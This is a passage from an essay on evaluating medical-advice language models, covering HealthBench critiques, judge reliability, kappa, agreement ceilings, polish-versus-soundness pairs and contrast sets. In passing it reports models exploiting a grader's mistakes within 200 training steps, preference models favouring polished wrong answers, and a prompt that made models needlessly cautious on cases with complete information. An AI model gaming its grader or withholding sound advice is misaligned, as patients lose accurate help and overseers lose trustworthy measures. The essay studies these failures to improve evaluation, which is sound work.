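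A more basic objection, from Draelos and colleagues, is that HealthBench penalizes unsafe advice only if a physician foresaw it and wrote a criterion against it, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. For example, a model might warn the kidney patient against ibuprofen but recommend naproxen, another NSAID. If the criterion mentions only ibuprofen, the answer passes, though a physician who read the whole answer would probably notice the error.

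More work went into each rubric in *HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 successor. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each one in three phases. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 525 cases and gives a score adjusted for length, because longer answers can sway automated graders. Adjudication should catch careless or one-sided criteria, but it produces a single agreed rubric, which doesn't show how often the physicians would have agreed working alone. The questions also come from clinicians, who are more likely than patients to know which facts matter and mention them.

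Another option is to use a physician's own reply as the standard. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare five models' answers with physicians' replies in 238 conversations between patients and verified physicians on a Reddit forum. An answer was fully correct only if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency, and added no errors. GPT-5's answers were fully correct 41.2% of the time. All five models did worse as patients asked follow-up questions, and wrong answers were roughly three times as common by the third question.

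It is hard to say how bad 41.2% is, because another physician might also have left out one of the first physician's warnings or recommended a different next step for good reasons. Unless a second physician takes the same test, we can't separate the model's mistakes from ordinary differences between doctors.

### Rare errors and unreliable raters

Even when several physicians rate the answers, a test can contain too few bad answers to be informative. Afrasyab (2026) had this problem in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* when checking how well language models judge the safety of clinical answers. Four models answered clinical questions, many of which lacked important details. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment on insufficient evidence without making the uncertainty clear or asking for the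 missing details.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of the answers unsafe. When the prompt told the models to check first whether they had enough evidence, the rate fell by 24.7 percentage points. The fall was only 13.1 points when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers. Of the answers both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Afrasyab had three physicians review samples to find out which judge was more accurate, without telling them the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts.

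The first sample had 120 answers. A majority of physicians rated only about eight of them (6.7%) unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano, the judge, rated 44% unsafe. The judge was clearly too strict, but eight unsafe answers are too few to show how often it would miss a dangerous one.

Rare errors also make raw agreement misleading. A rater who called every answer in this sample safe would agree with the majority about 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

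$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The rater who calls everything safe gets a kappa of 0. If two raters each call 5% of answers unsafe, they would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, their kappa is only 0.47.

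The second sample had 90 answers, mostly ones on which the two judges disagreed. One physician called 87.8% of these unsafe, after calling 5.8% of the first sample unsafe. That physician also gave nearly identical explanations for 79 of the 90 answers and reported none as cut off, while the other two physicians reported 17 and 19. Afrasyab excluded these ratings. The remaining two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the answers they could judge and called all 46 disputed answers safe.

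The written explanations made this exclusion easier to defend, because without them it would have looked more like discarding a physician for disagreeing. If each answer had gone to only one physician, as in the study of 888 answers, there would have been no ratings from the other two physicians for comparison. Researchers should still set their criteria for excluding a rater in advance, because it is tempting to find reasons afterwards.

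Afrasyab then built a third sample to measure sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags. These 72 answers came from questions with missing details and from prompts likely to produce overconfident answers, including some that demanded a definite answer. Afrasyab chose them without looking at the judges' verdicts. Picking answers that GPT-5.4-nano had already flagged would have left out the unsafe answers it missed and made its sensitivity look too high.

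Even in this enriched sample, a majority of the physicians called only 6 of the 66 judgeable answers unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. It also flagged 45% of the safe answers. Two of the physicians agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.92), but the third agreed less with them (kappa 0.51 to 0.57). At the first sample's rate of unsafe answers, it would take about 750 random answers to find 50 unsafe ones, so enrichment is hard to avoid.

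Asking raters only about safety is also too narrow. The prompt that reduced unsafe answers also made models hold back when they had enough information. On cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, though another language model scored the answers and no physician checked the scores. Raters who consider only safety may prefer the careful answer for every patient with back pain, even one with healthy kidneys.

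### How far raters can agree

A test of judgement needs a human agreement ceiling, the rate at which one qualified rater agrees with another. Without this figure, we can't tell whether a model scores low because it is poor or because the question has no settled answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) dealt with this problem outside medicine when it tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which also have no answer key.

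Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten AI safety researchers rated them. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5 and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a sensible precaution, because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. Agreement between the pairs looked like this:

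| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (%) | Agreement after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely better than a coin toss, and discussion alone didn't raise it. Among comparisons made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Those two figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance.

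Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Among physicians, discussion should resolve the first two kinds of disagreement, for example if one of them has overlooked the patient's kidney disease, but not necessarily the others. Two physicians can know the same facts and still weigh severe pain against a small risk to the kidneys differently, and a test shouldn't treat either as wrong.

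For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. For many of these pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. The more usual method, which uses only researchers who scored both, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

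The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

A simple calculation shows what the ceiling means. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

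$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two raters agree 77% of the time, $q$ is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match one rater's choices 87% of the time, so a model can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. The same model would score 80% if raters agreed 68% of the time. If they agreed only 53% of the time, it would score 62% and would be hard to distinguish from a mediocre model in a test.

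The assumption that raters err independently is a strong one. If they share a bias, they can all agree and all be wrong. The annotators in the LIMA experiment, for example, may have agreed partly because they liked the same layout. Lay raters who all preferred the ibuprofen answer because it sounded sympathetic would also have a high agreement score.

Filtering for confident ratings and large gaps also removes pairs that are hard to judge, and some of the advice that matters most is only subtly wrong. The kidney patient's pair could survive such a filter, because a physician who notices the diagnosis should see a large gap between two equally fluent answers. A pair where the better answer depends on how much pain justifies a small risk probably wouldn't survive, and a high score on the remaining pairs would be weak evidence about pairs like it.

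### Ratings that count as evidence

To count as evidence about grounds, ratings should come from clinicians who know the subject and don't know who wrote the answers. The clinicians also need to see what the patient said and judge the answer for that patient, because the ibuprofen answer would deserve a good rating as general advice for back pain.

The physicians should also write down the reason for their choice before they hear anyone else's, so that researchers can tell whether they chose the careful answer because it mentioned the kidney disease or because it sounded more thorough. People can invent reasons after deciding, so it helps to have the same physicians rate the same two answers for a patient with normal kidneys. If they still prefer the careful answer and still call it more thorough, they were probably rating caution.

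Finally, at least two clinicians should rate each pair independently, so that researchers can measure agreement on both the verdict and the reason. Suppose two physicians both prefer the careful answer, but one cites the patient's kidneys and the other dislikes recommending any drug without an examination. They would disagree about the patient with normal kidneys, so a model can't match both of them on that case.

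## A test for medical dialogue

Researchers could compare the three views directly by training copies of one base model on different versions of the same medical answers, then checking whether each copy ranks new answers as clinicians do. The test proposed here combines published methods. Several studies have run parts of it, but none is known to have run all of it.

The choice of health advice goes back to Ajeya Cotra, who proposed in 2021 that researchers practise aligning models on tasks where a model may know more than it tells the person asking. She suggested having non-experts train the model and experts check the result, an approach researchers call sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) adapted the idea to experts who can judge only a few answers.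 It used a stronger language model in place of the expert, and the tasks were short stories and research plans, not medicine.

### Four versions of the training data

Experts would first write answers for matched patients, who differ in one fact that matters. For example, the kidney patient gets the careful answer, and a patient with the same back pain but normal kidneys gets the ibuprofen answer. This material gives four training sets:

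| Training set | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Sound answers | Each question with the answer written for that patient |
| Sound answers with reasons | The same, with a short note before the answer on which facts about the patient decided the advice |
| Misleading answers | Each question with the answer written for the matched patient |
| Rated pairs | Each question with both answers and the clinicians' choice between them |

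The misleading set swaps answers as in the earlier example, so it has the same tone, length and general medical facts as the sound set. Half its answers are risky for the patient and the other half are needlessly cautious. The experts would have to avoid phrases like "because of your kidney disease" in the answers, which would make the swap obvious.

The same arrangement helps with the rated pairs. Each answer wins for one patient and loses for the other, so a model can't reduce its loss by learning that one answer is better in general. Pairs from other sources often let a model reduce its loss by learning general differences between winners and losers. According to *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), which studied medical models that also read images, developers often use an expert's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the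 loser. The expert's answers are usually shorter and more structured. After DPO on such pairs, the model copied the length of the expert's answers and ranked pairs better without becoming more accurate about medicine.

To rank two answers, the model trained on notes would first write its own note about the patient, then score both answers given that note. A control model could train on notes from unrelated patients, to separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of writing a note at all. Ye and Benton's results suggest that the content matters. They trained a grading model on the expert's judgements and used its scores to train another model. When the grader had learned only from numerical scores, the other model began to exploit its mistakes within 200 training steps. A grader that had learned from written feedback was much harder to exploit. But that feedback covered answers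 of varying quality, so the results don't show what reasons add when all the answers are good.

The model for rated pairs would start from the model trained on sound answers and continue training with DPO. For a fair comparison, another copy of the sound-answers model should continue ordinary SFT for the same number of updates. Each version also needs several runs. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and report considerable variation between runs on identical data.

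The test patients should have combinations of drugs and diseases that appear in none of the training sets. Clinicians' ratings of the test answers should not be used in any training or in decisions such as when to stop training. A separate set of rated answers can guide those decisions.

### Pairs in which polish and soundness conflict

For each test question, experts would write a sound answer and a misleading one, each in a polished and a plain version. For the kidney patient, the polished misleading answer could be the sympathetic one about a short course of ibuprofen. A plain sound answer might read: "No ibuprofen unless your doctor OKs it, it can hurt the kidneys. Paracetamol now and then is safer."

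| Type of pair | Sound answer | Misleading answer | Accuracy from form alone | Accuracy from grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Polished | Plain | 100% | High |
| Conflicting | Plain | Polished | 0% | High |

A model that always chose the polished answer would average 50%, the same as guessing. A model that mostly follows polish but has some medical judgement might get 95% of the agreeing pairs right and 35% of the conflicting ones. Its average of 65% would look like moderate understanding, even though it would usually choose bad advice when that advice was better written.

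Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, ran this kind of test on nearly 40 preference models. They collected right and wrong answers about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one in plainer styles. This gave three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Four of their results show how much an average can hide:

| Preference model | Right answer has the richer style (%) | Same style (%) | Wrong answer has the richer style (%) | Average (%) |
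|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The last two models have almost the same average, but BTRM strongly favours the richer style, while SOLAR slightly favours the plainer one. Skywork has the highest average of the models tested, yet it does worse than guessing when the wrong answer has the richer style. These models are now old, but researchers still use the design, for example in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

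Log-probabilities can separate the two influences more finely. Suppose that soundness adds $g$ to an answer's lead over the other answer, and polish adds $f$. The sound answer's lead is then

$$d_{\text{agree}} = g + f, \qquad d_{\text{conflict}} = g - f$$

so $g$ is half the sum of the two leads and $f$ is half their difference. If the sound answer leads by 9 units in the agreeing pair and trails by 5 in the conflicting pair, then $g = 2$ and $f = 7$. This model leans towards the sound advice, but polish matters more than three times as much. The calculation assumes that polish helps sound and misleading answers equally. Researchers should also choose the scoring method in advance, because it can change the result. When Liu and colleagues ranked answers with DPO-trained models, scoring them relative to a reference model raised average accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

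Rewriting an answer in another style can also change its medical content. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used language models to check 3,000 retellings of patients' cases for added information that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The strictest model found only 8 questions with no such addition in either of two kinds of retelling. The retellings described patients and were not answers, but a polished answer could easily gain a warning that the plain version lacks. Clinicians should check that both versions give the same advice.

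A simple classifier given only features like length and vocabulary can reveal other accidental clues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used this check on its own test answers, and no such classifier exceeded 65% accuracy. Caution is one obvious clue in the medical test. If the sound answer is always the one that warns against a drug, a model could do well on both types of pair by always choosing the warning. The test therefore needs equal numbers of patients for whom the warning is right and for whom it is wrong.

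The clinicians should rate soundness separately from their overall preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each one. In 46.0% of these, the chosen answer had no higher rating for harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, which do no damage when both answers are safe, and the chosen answer was rated less safe in only 4.0%. The more relevant finding is that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Length isn't a medical matter, though completeness partly is, since an answer that omits a warning is incomplete.

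### Changing one fact about the patient

The crossed pairs don't show whether the model used the patient's circumstances. Researchers can check this by changing one fact at a time, as in the earlier edits to the kidney patient's question, using clinicians' rankings as the standard.

The method comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A contrast set is a group of test examples that experts make by changing an original example slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They also measured consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every version right.

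Consistency exposes a model that ignores the patient. If it always prefers the ibuprofen answer, it will be wrong for the kidney patient and right for the matched patient with normal kidneys, so its accuracy will be 50% but its consistency will be zero. Guessing would give a consistency of 25% on such pairs, and a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would reach 64%.

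Each change must alter the correct answer without altering much else. In a valid example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a question asks for a dose of the blood thinner heparin, and the patient's weight changes from 50 to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In an invalid example, the patient's sex changes, which is plausible but doesn't affect the answer. Even simple edits need checking by hand. *DeVisE* (2025), which changed one item at a time in hospital notes, reports manually correcting errors in about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted.

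Deleting the kidney patient's diagnosis may shift a clinician's preference toward ibuprofen less than reporting normal kidneys would, because a clinician who sees no medical history may want to ask about the kidneys before recommending it. The test should include both changes and have clinicians rate how far each one shifts their preference. They could use a scale like the one in *ER-Reason* (2025), where emergency physicians scored how far each new finding raised or lowered the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2.

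The test needs irrelevant changes as a control. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) found that unrelated details about a patient's skin could move models away from a diagnosis of hernia and towards skin disease or allergy. If changing the kidney patient's former job moves the model's ranking as much as changing the diagnosis, the model is reacting to edits in general.

Results on diagnosis suggest that many models would do badly. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases by replacing the evidence that distinguished one disease from another. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but got both versions right in only 15.8% of pairs. In about half of the pairs where it got the original right, it gave the same diagnosis after the evidence changed. Physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

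The original cases were chosen because their two leading diagnoses had almost equal estimated probabilities, so ordinary cases may be easier. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5. And choosing a diagnosis is a different task from choosing advice for someone whose diagnosis is already known, like the kidney patient.

### Answers the model writes itself

Each model should also answer the test questions freely, because a model can improve at ranking answers without improving at writing them, and vice versa. For example, SFT on corrected translations greatly improved a model's Russian but not its rankings, while the medical models ranked pairs better after DPO but were no more accurate. Liu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.55, which wasn't statistically significant, between preference models' scores on their test and the performance of language models trained with those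 preference models.

The test answers may also be unlike anything the model would write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that ranking accuracy on a benchmark can mislead for this reason. A remedy is to have clinicians rate two answers the model wrote to the same question, then check whether the model's own scores agree with their ratings.

Clinicians would rate the free answers for soundness and polish without knowing which model wrote them. About 200 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 20% and a 10% rate of unsound advice. The questions should again come in matched pairs.

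### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy on the conflicting pairs is 60%, and researchers want an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing with the usual two-sided 5% test. The number of pairs they need is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The test also needs a similar number of agreeing pairs. With 92 pairs, as in the earlier test of judgement about AI safety proposals, researchers would detect a true accuracy of 60% only about half the time. They would need about 780 pairs to distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing.

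These figures assume independent pairs. If each patient's case supplied four pairs and results within a case had a correlation of 0.5, the researchers would need 2.5 times as many pairs, or 485 from about 120 cases. Writing more cases is better than producing many versions of a few.

Comparing two trained models requires a separate calculation, because both models rank the same pairs. Only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help distinguish them. If the models differ this way on 30% of pairs, detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy with the same reliability takes about 233 pairs.

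Scores also need adjusting for how often clinicians agree. A simple adjustment is

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 50}{\text{ceiling} - 50}$$

with both quantities in percent and accuracy measured against one clinician's choices. Guessing then scores 0, and a model that agrees with a clinician as often as another clinician does scores 1. For a plausible ceiling, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that clinical experts agreed on 69% to 78% of rubric items, depending on the kind of item. Agreement on preference pairs could be higher or lower.

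An accuracy of 60% gives a scaled score of 10/28, or 0.36, if the ceiling is 78%, and 0.53 if the ceiling is 69%. Sampling error affects the score even more. An accuracy of 60% on 194 pairs has a margin of about 7 points either way, so with the 78% ceiling the scaled score could be from 0.11 to 0.60. A score can exceed 1, since a model can agree with one clinician more often than a second clinician does.

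Researchers should measure the ceiling set by clinician agreement separately for pairs where polish and soundness favor the same answer and pairs where they favor different answers. If polish sways some clinicians, clinicians will agree with each other less on the conflicting pairs, and a single combined ceiling would make the model look worse on those pairs than it is.

### What each view predicts

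The views differ most on the conflicting pairs and the one-fact changes, for drugs and diseases that the training data didn't cover.

| Comparison | Form view | Substance view | Comparison view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers against the base model | No better | Better, if the patients vary enough | Little better |
| Adding reasons to the sound answers | No further gain | A clear gain | Little gain, unless the reasons explain why another answer is worse |
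| Misleading answers against sound answers | No difference | Clearly worse | Slightly worse |
| Rated pairs against sound answers | No firm prediction | Similar, if the sound answers are rich enough | Clearly better |

A difference between the models trained on sound and misleading answers would be evidence against the form view, because both sets of answers have the same form. The direction of the difference would matter, because the misleading set might just teach a model to ignore medical histories, as the Sokoban models learned to ignore instructions that never varied. But if that model reversed its rankings, favouring risky drugs for exactly the patients who should avoid them, it would have learned from demonstrations alone that the advice depends on the patient's condition. A defender of the form view could still say that the medical knowledge came from pretraining, but not that the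 demonstrations taught only a format.

A strong base model would count against the substance view if it gained nothing from long training on varied patients and written reasons but improved markedly with the rated pairs. The pairs contain the same answers, so this result would show that the model could learn the distinction from a different kind of training. Failure with a small base model or a short training run wouldn't refute the view, since its supporters already expect that.

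The comparison view would lose support if a model trained on sound answers, with or without reasons, performed as well as the one trained on rated pairs. This would count against the view only if the notes didn't describe the misleading answer, because the view already includes the idea that explaining how two answers differ can help. The test would also have to be large enough. With the 233 pairs in the example above, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the models could appear tied even if the rated pairs gave a modest advantage.

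If none of the four models improved, including the one trained on rated pairs, the result wouldn't count against any particular view. The base model might lack the medical knowledge, or the training might have been too weak to change its rankings, which often happens with DPO.

### The closest experiment so far

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, came closest to running part of this test. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on good answers to medical tasks, then trained them further with DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. In the most relevant task, the models answered 410 questions about diagnosis and treatment from medical licensing exams without seeing the multiple-choice options. At least two physicians graded each answer, agreeing 97.2% of the time.

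| Model | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 28 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 33 | 40 |

Both kinds of training helped, and the gains from DPO were statistically significant. The rejected answers were wrong options from the same exam questions, so the model couldn't have gained much by learning a more polished style. This supports the comparison view, but it also supports a weaker version of the substance view, since most of Llama's improvement came from training on good answers alone, though some of that may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

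Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens word association while DPO enables deeper comprehension. Their results don't test this explanation, because they didn't train a model on misleading answers or change single facts about a patient. Their exam questions also have settled answers, which advice often lacks. On the simpler task of spotting urinary infections in written cases, SFT already worked almost perfectly and DPO added nothing. DPO improved their models' summaries, but GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so the models may have learned to write like GPT-4.

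### Ways the test could mislead

Pretraining is the hardest influence to rule out. The base model may already rank many of the answers correctly, so a high score after SFT isn't evidence that the demonstrations helped. Researchers should test the base model on the same pairs, measure how much each kind of training changes its results, and repeat the experiment with a base model that had less medical pretraining. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) found in a chest X-ray experiment that training on free-form reasoning worked moderately well for a medically pretrained model but failed for a general one. Reasons might therefore help only when the model already has the knowledge needed to use them.

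Invented drugs could reduce the role of pretraining. The question could include a short leaflet for a fictional painkiller, with a warning for people with kidney disease. The drug couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data, so the model would have to connect the leaflet to the patient. This is easier than the ibuprofen case in one respect, because the leaflet supplies the decisive fact and the model doesn't have to recall it.

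A model should know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, but it shouldn't have seen the test questions with their ratings. To prevent leaks, the researchers should write new cases after the base model's training data ends and keep them private. Changing one fact in a case also gives some protection, since a model that had memorized the original answer would tend to repeat it after the change.

These precautions may not rule out every shortcut. A model could learn that any abnormal test result calls for the more cautious answer, which would be right for many drugs but wrong for others. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model lacks the intended ability but can't confirm that the model has it, because nobody can write every relevant variation. If a model passed, clinicians who had not helped design the test could look for patients for whom it ranks the answers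 wrongly.
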